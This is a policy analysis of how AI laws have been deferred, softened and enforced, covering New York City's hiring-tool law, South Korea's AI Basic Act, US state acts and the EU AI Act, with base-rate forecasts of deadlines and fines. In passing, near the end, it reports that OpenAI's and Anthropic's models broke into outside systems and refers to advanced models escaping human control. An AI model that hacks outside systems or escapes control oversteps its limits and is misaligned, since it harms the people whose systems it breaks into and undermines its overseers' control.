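In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

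An earlier academic study checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because some had no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. But the department can't easily tell these employers from violators, since the law doesn't require employers to report which tools they use. A regulator that waits for complaints will also receive few, because rejected candidates rarely know that a tool scored them.

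### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. Companies offering "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results where possible and provide human oversight. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties.

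Before South Korea's act took effect, the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), so the grace period matters less to a large company than the cost of complying or the embarrassment of being publicly ordered to comply.

### Counting the laws

| Law | Enacted | Original start | Actual or current start | Later changes | Enforcement so far |
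|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | December 2021 | January 2023 | On time | Rules narrowed its reach | None for six months, then weak |
| Utah | March 2024 | May 2024 | On time | Softened and strengthened | No known fine |
| Colorado, first act | May 2024 | February 2026 | June 2026, on paper | Replaced by a weaker act | None |
| Illinois, employment | August 2024 | January 2026 | On time | None known | No known penalty |
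| California, SB 942 | September 2024 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Strengthened | No known fine |
| South Korea | December 2024 | January 2026 | On time | No major change known | No fines for at least a year |
| Texas | June 2025 | January 2026 | On time | None known | No known fine |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | On time | None known | No known fine |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | March 2026 | January 2027 | Softened | Not yet started |
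| Colorado, second act | May 2026 | January 2027 | Pending | None | Not yet started |

The original start dates of nine of the ten laws have passed, and legislators deferred three of those nine. With the correction used for the fixed lists, the estimated deferral rate is 36%, with a 90% interval from 15% to 61%. If the amended RAISE Act were counted as the original law, there would be two deferrals among eight laws, and the estimate would fall to 30%. Legislators also weakened three of the nine laws (Colorado's, New York State's and Utah's) and strengthened two (SB 942 and Utah's).

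The rates may be too high because these are prominent laws, not a sample chosen by a rule. The enforcement column also provides little information about the newer laws, because five of the nine first applied in full during 2026.

### Did broad laws fare worse?

Including the EU AI Act, ten laws have reached at least one major start date or were originally due to by now. The EU act, Colorado's first act and South Korea's act are the broad ones, imposing risk management duties on AI decisions in many sectors. Legislators deferred two of these three laws and two of the other seven. If breadth made no difference, at least two of the three broad laws would be among the four deferred ones a third of the time by chance. Three cases are far too few to show that broad laws are more likely to be deferred.

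The EU and Colorado laws, both broad, were also delayed for different reasons. The EU's high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards were not ready. Colorado's act let companies rely on existing risk frameworks and could take effect without rules from the attorney general. Its main weakness was political, since the governor who signed it wanted it changed.

Colorado, New York and the EU weakened or delayed duties to prevent harm more than duties to disclose, probably because disclosure costs companies less and leaves them free to sell the same product. Colorado kept its notices but dropped its impact assessments. New York kept the duty to publish safety plans but dropped the ban on risky releases. The EU kept the August 2026 date for telling people when they are talking to a chatbot but postponed the high-risk rules. South Korea is an exception so far, since both kinds of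 duty started together.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws by statute, but it has repeatedly declined to. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

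President Trump then put pressure on states through an executive order in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department later intervened in xAI's challenge to that law, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). The White House also opposed a Utah bill on advanced AI models in February 2026, and the bill did not pass.

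Companies must comply with state AI laws despite the order unless a court or Congress intervenes. The White House asked Congress for a national framework in March 2026. No federal law had overridden or paused state AI rules by June, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, and none seems to have passed since. The order may have discouraged states from passing new laws, an effect that a count of enacted laws would not show. A federal override could suspend several of the laws in the table on the same day, including some that took effect on time.

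## Forecasting AI deadlines and enforcement

The fixed lists of laws excluded AI laws so that these could later be used to test the rates calculated from the lists. Ten AI laws in the EU, the United States and South Korea have reached their original start dates. Legislators deferred four of them: the EU AI Act, Colorado's first act, California's SB 942 and New York's RAISE Act. At the 6% rate for digital laws, the expected number of delays among the ten was about 0.6.

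### Testing the historical rates

| Historical rate | Predicted delays among ten laws | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Digital laws (6%) | 0.6 | 1% |
| All four fixed lists together (24%) | 2.4 | 22% |
| Financial, product safety and sustainability laws (41%) | 4.1 | 61% |

The last column accounts for chance and for uncertainty about each rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the digital rate and the AI record. Treating the amended RAISE Act as the original law leaves three delays among nine laws. At the digital rate, that would still happen only about 3% of the time. The AI record is well within the range expected from the other two rates.

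That doesn't prove that AI laws are delayed for the same reasons as financial or product safety laws. The EU delayed its high-risk rules because standards weren't ready, much as it delayed MiFID II because a database wasn't ready, but the three American delays had other causes. Nine of the ten laws come from outside the EU, while all the laws on the fixed lists are EU laws. American states might defer technology laws of every kind more often than the EU does, and there is no list of older state laws that would let us check. The safest conclusion is that 6% is too low a starting point for an AI law.

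The gap is wider for softening. Laws on the digital list were softened at a rate of about 1.3% a year. The AI laws, including Colorado's second act, have about 20 law-years in total, counting each law from enactment until its first softening or December 2026. At the historical rate, we would expect 0.3 softened laws in that time, but legislators softened four: the EU, Utah and New York laws and Colorado's first act. A result that high had about a 0.2% chance. Legislators have softened AI laws at a rate of roughly 20% a year, although few of these laws have been in force long enough to show whether that will continue.

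### From a base rate to a forecast

A forecaster can adjust a base rate for the details of a case by turning it into odds. A 25% chance of delay means odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal:

new odds = old odds × (share of late laws with the signal ÷ share of punctual laws with the signal)

The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. A signal that is equally common among late and on-time laws has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds.

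Large companies got more time for 7 of the 29 accounting standards. Of those 7, 5 required especially large amounts of new data or calculation, as did 3 of the 22 standards that were not delayed. Such requirements were therefore 5.2 times as common among the delayed standards (5/7 divided by 3/22). With so few cases, it is safer to add one case with the requirement and one without to each group, which lowers the ratio to 4 (6/9 divided by 4/24). Missing technical standards create a similar dependence on unfinished work, so 4 is a reasonable ratio for them when the starting rate comes from laws of all kinds.

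A formal proposal to postpone is a much stronger signal of delay. Proposals preceded all eight deferrals on the four fixed lists, and apparently none of the 28 laws that stayed on schedule had one. With the same correction, the likelihood ratio is 9/10 divided by 1/30, or 27. If the chance of delay starts at 24%, the rate for all four lists, a proposal raises it to 89%, close to the 86% success rate of EU postponement proposals.

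The effects of elections and lawsuits are harder to quantify. The effect Brenner and Fazekas found for a change of governing party supports a ratio of roughly 1.3, at least for laws without an impact assessment. For lawsuits, we can calculate a rate from NetChoice's challenges to children's online safety laws, but not a ratio, because there is no count of lawsuits against laws that started on time. Those cases also depended on free speech arguments, which matter less for a law on hiring or lending.

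Multiplying ratios works only if each signal adds new information. Missing standards and a proposal to postpone usually overlap, because the Commission often proposes a delay because standards or systems are missing. A forecaster who starts from 24% and multiplies the odds by both 4 and 27 reaches 97%, well above the 86% success rate, even though most of the laws behind that rate were also waiting for something. Once a proposal exists, the forecaster should use its ratio and mostly ignore the missing standards that prompted it.

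The choice of reference class can introduce the same mistake unnoticed. Most of the EU laws that legislators have postponed once were waiting for a database, a standard or a certifier. A rate calculated from those laws already reflects missing standards, so applying the full ratio of 4 would count them twice.

### Four forecasts from 6 December 2026

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates. Each range shows roughly how far the estimate would move if its weakest input were wrong by a plausible amount.

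| Question | Counts as yes if | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the Annex III duties apply on 2 December 2027? | The high-risk duties legally bind new Annex III systems in general on that day. A later date for a single listed use, or a promise not to enforce, doesn't change the answer. | 66% | 45% to 84% |
| Do the Annex I duties apply on 2 August 2028? | The high-risk duties legally bind new AI in most Annex I products on that day. Machinery doesn't count, nor do limits on duties under a single product law. | 56% | 40% to 75% |
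| Does Colorado's new act start on 1 January 2027 unchanged? | The act binds companies on that day in the text signed in May 2026, and no new court order suspends it for companies in general. Late rules and lenient enforcement don't matter. | 93% | 85% to 98% |
| Does the AI Office fine a general-purpose model provider by the end of 2028? | The Commission announces a fine of any size by 31 December 2028 for breaking the AI Act's rules on such models, including the rules on answering its requests. A later appeal doesn't matter. | 46% | 30% to 70% |

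#### Annex III

The closest reference class is the twelve EU laws that legislators or the Commission had already deferred once. Six were deferred again, but two of those don't match the question. The medical device rules began to apply on their postponed date before older products got more time, and the second PRIIPs deferral covered only investment funds. That leaves four of twelve, or 36% using Laplace's rule of succession (odds of 0.56).

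Only one of the harmonised standards had legal recognition by October 2026. The reference class already mostly accounts for missing standards, so this multiplies the odds of another postponement by only 1.3, which is a judgement. However, the Commission had not proposed a new date with 361 days to go. This is only mildly reassuring, because in at least seven of the ten EU postponements, including the AI Act's own, the proposal came less than a year before the old date. It therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.7. Applying both factors to the starting odds of 0.56 gives odds of 0.51, or a 34% chance of another postponement.

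The weakest input is the starting rate, which is based on four cases. Its 90% interval is 17% to 57%, and the range in the table comes from applying the calculation to that interval.

The timing of any new proposal will matter. The Council took 114 days to settle its negotiating position on the first postponement, going by dates from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and 222 days to adopt it. At that pace, a proposal that also reopened the Act's content would have to appear by about 24 April 2027 to be adopted in time. One that changed only the date could appear as late as mid-September, based on the eleven-week median for earlier postponements. If the Commission makes either kind of proposal, the chance that the deadline will move rises to about 86%.

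The extra time may also fail to satisfy the Act's critics. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholarship, argued that most of the Act's problems concern its design, not its timing. If that view spreads, lawmakers will have a reason besides missing standards to reopen the law.

#### Annex I

The Annex I forecast depends on the Annex III forecast, because EU legislators usually move neighbouring dates together. They postponed both dates in 2026 and had earlier moved the deadlines for several classes of medical device at once. If the Annex III date moves again, there is perhaps an 80% chance that the Annex I date will move too.

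If the Annex III duties start on time, the chance that the Annex I date moves on its own is perhaps 25%. The fixed list of product safety laws gave a deferral rate of 33%, but a successful start in December 2027 would suggest that the standards and authorities were working. The overall chance of a move is

0.34 × 0.80 + 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.44.

The 25% is the weakest input, because the Commission still has to decide how the Act will fit with other product laws. CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission's guidelines on the overlap are due by 1 August 2027. Late or confusing guidelines would be an early warning.

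On these assumptions, the chance that both dates hold is 0.66 × 0.75, or about 50%. Multiplying 66% by 56% gives 37%, which is too low because the two forecasts are linked.

#### Colorado

Legislators deferred three of the nine state, city and Korean AI laws. Adding one case to each outcome gives a deferral rate of 36%, or odds of 0.57. In all three deferrals, legislators agreed the delay more than two months before the original start date. Colorado's new act starts in 26 days with no delay agreed, so it looks like the six laws that started on time. After adding one law with an agreed delay and one without to each group, the share with no delay agreed at this stage is 1/5 for the deferred laws and 7/8 for the others, a ratio of 0.23. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers the chance of a delay to about 12%.

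Colorado's legislature doesn't meet in regular session until mid-January, so a delay would require a special session. Applying a further ratio of 0.2, again a judgement, brings the chance of a delay below 3%. The next governor also takes office after the act starts, so the election has little effect on this forecast.

In October, the technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. They were seeking changes to the attorney general's detailed rules, but he can't rewrite the act. Crenshaw seemed to recognise that the attorney general might lack the power to grant a binding extension, and asked him to say so on the record if that was the case.

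A court order could also change the law, though its probability is the weakest input to this forecast. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, but that lawsuit challenged the 2024 act. A new order would have to come within 26 days and apply to a law that lacks the duties xAI objected to most. Allowing a 4% chance of such an order brings the total chance of a change to just under 7%.

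#### The first AI Office fine

The AI Office gained its power to fine on 2 August 2026, which leaves 29 months until the end of 2028. The first fines under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act took 13 and 27 months, and Ireland's first large GDPR fine took 39. Two of the three came within 29 months. Adding one success and one failure to correct for the small sample gives a base rate of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, for a first AI Office fine by the end of 2028.

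Three judgements adjust those odds:

- Public alarm after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems gets a ratio of 1.2. The AI Office's later requests to both companies get no ratio of their own, because the same incidents prompted them.
- The dispute over whether the Act covers models that are still in testing gets 0.6. It threatens the most prominent cases, though not every possible case.
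- The AI Office's limited staff gets 0.8. It has over 125 people, according to Forkast, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 to monitor AI companies. But Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, called it significantly underresourced for its task and noted that the unit supervising the riskiest models was small.

The resulting odds are 0.86, a probability of 46%. The lengths of past cases suggest a similar probability. If the AI Office opens a formal case in January 2027, it will have almost two years to finish. Five Commission cases under the two earlier laws ended in fines, of which two took 13 months, one took 24 and two took 28. These figures exclude cases that ended without a fine. The AI Act also allows this outcome, since the Commission can accept binding commitments from a company and take no further action.

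A company could also be fined for giving poor answers. Forkast notes that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for other violations, and such a case should be easier to prove than a failure to manage risk. General-purpose models also have no harmonised standards to be judged against yet, because the European Commission had not requested any by October 2026.

The weakest input is the reference class of three laws. If the forecast used France's first large GDPR fine, which took eight months, instead of Ireland's, the starting rate would rise to 80% and the forecast to 70%.

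### What forecasters and markets predicted

Few public forecasts deal with the AI Act after enactment, and none seems to cover whether the deadlines for high-risk systems would move. The closest is Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a small play-money market. On 9 May 2026 it gave a 63% chance of formal action against a developer of the most advanced models during 2026. A publicly announced request for information would count as formal action.

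The AI Office sent such requests for information in August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed them in a speech on 14 October. The question should therefore resolve yes, although the market was not due to close until 31 December. That result would provide little evidence about fines, because the threshold for requesting information is much lower.

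Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, has asked more questions about how the Act was made. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) gave a 62% chance that Parliament would endorse one before 16 June 2023, and it did. Beck, Aldred and Morrison's *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023) asked about what the Act now calls general-purpose models. The forecast was 99% when the question resolved yes in July 2024.

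In November 2025, Metaculus put the probability that the European Commission would officially class at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as a systemic risk by the end of 2025 at 35% (*Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model*, 2025).

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

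| Question | Probability | Date of forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its position before 16 June 2023 | 62% | June 2023 | Yes | 0.14 |
| The Act regulates foundation models | 99% | At the close | Yes | Below 0.001 |
| Formal action against a leading developer in 2026 | 63% | May 2026 | Yes, by the stated criteria | 0.14, provisional |
| A model classed as a systemic risk by the end of 2025 | 35% | November 2025 | Unclear | Not scored |

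These scores beat a coin toss but aren't strong evidence of skill. The 99% forecast was nearly certain to score well, because negotiators had agreed to regulate such models months before the question closed. All three scored events happened, so a forecaster who always answered yes would have done even better.

*When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021) asked for a date instead of a probability. The final community forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the actual date. The question opened in December 2021, and forecasters could update their answers as the vote approached, so only an early forecast would show how well they had predicted the date.

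Commentary on the high-risk deadline had a mixed record. PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025) reported that Virkkunen acknowledged in June 2025 that a delay was possible. A month later, a Commission spokesman ruled one out. When talks broke down in April 2026, Tech Jack Solutions' *94 Days, No Extension, 12 Models in Scope* told companies that the August deadline was "now locked in". IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* noted that negotiators had already agreed on much, including the new date, and described a path to a deal in May.

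Base rates would have improved the forecast at that point. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, EU legislators had adopted all eight earlier proposals of this kind, which gives a rate of 90% after correcting for the small sample. As a forecast for the AI Act, that would have had a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better. Reading "locked in" as a 95% chance that the date would hold gives a score of 0.90. One failed negotiating session was weak evidence against a postponement that both sides wanted.

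### Is AI too different for these rates?

One could object that laws on share trading and medical devices are a poor guide to a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Some of the record supports this. AI laws have already lost duties faster than other digital laws did, and a standard that takes three years to write may describe systems that are no longer in use.

Rapid change can also speed up enforcement. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was discussing the hacking incidents with both companies two days before its powers began. By September it was publicly discussing recalling models, which Cornelißen described as new in connection with specific incidents. Legislators added the ban on sexualised images within months of the Grok scandal. Ireland's regulator faced no comparable emergency in the GDPR's first year, so its 39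 months may be too pessimistic an estimate for the AI Office.

Competition between governments could prolong delays. Verdict (2025) reported that President Trump had threatened retaliatory tariffs over EU digital rules, and cited campaign groups' estimate that large technology companies had spent over €151 million lobbying in Brussels that year. Governments may also fear that strict rules will drive AI companies elsewhere. When one government delays its rules, others can cite that as a reason to delay theirs, so several deadlines could slip together.

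These pressures affect the four forecasts differently. The recent alarm is about advanced models that escape human control, so it is more likely to speed up a fine than to keep the deadline for hiring and lending systems from being delayed. Competition affects both, but the EU kept its dates for general-purpose models in 2026 despite the tariff threats and lobbying.

The objection is a better reason to widen the ranges than to change the central estimates, because the two pressures work in opposite directions and nobody has measured either. Doubling or halving the odds is a reasonable allowance, and gives a range of about 50% to 80% for the chance that the Annex III date holds and about 30% to 63% for the chance of a fine by the end of 2028. On present evidence, neither pressure is strong enough to justify ignoring the older laws. The objection is weakest for Colorado, where only 26 days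 remain for anything to change.
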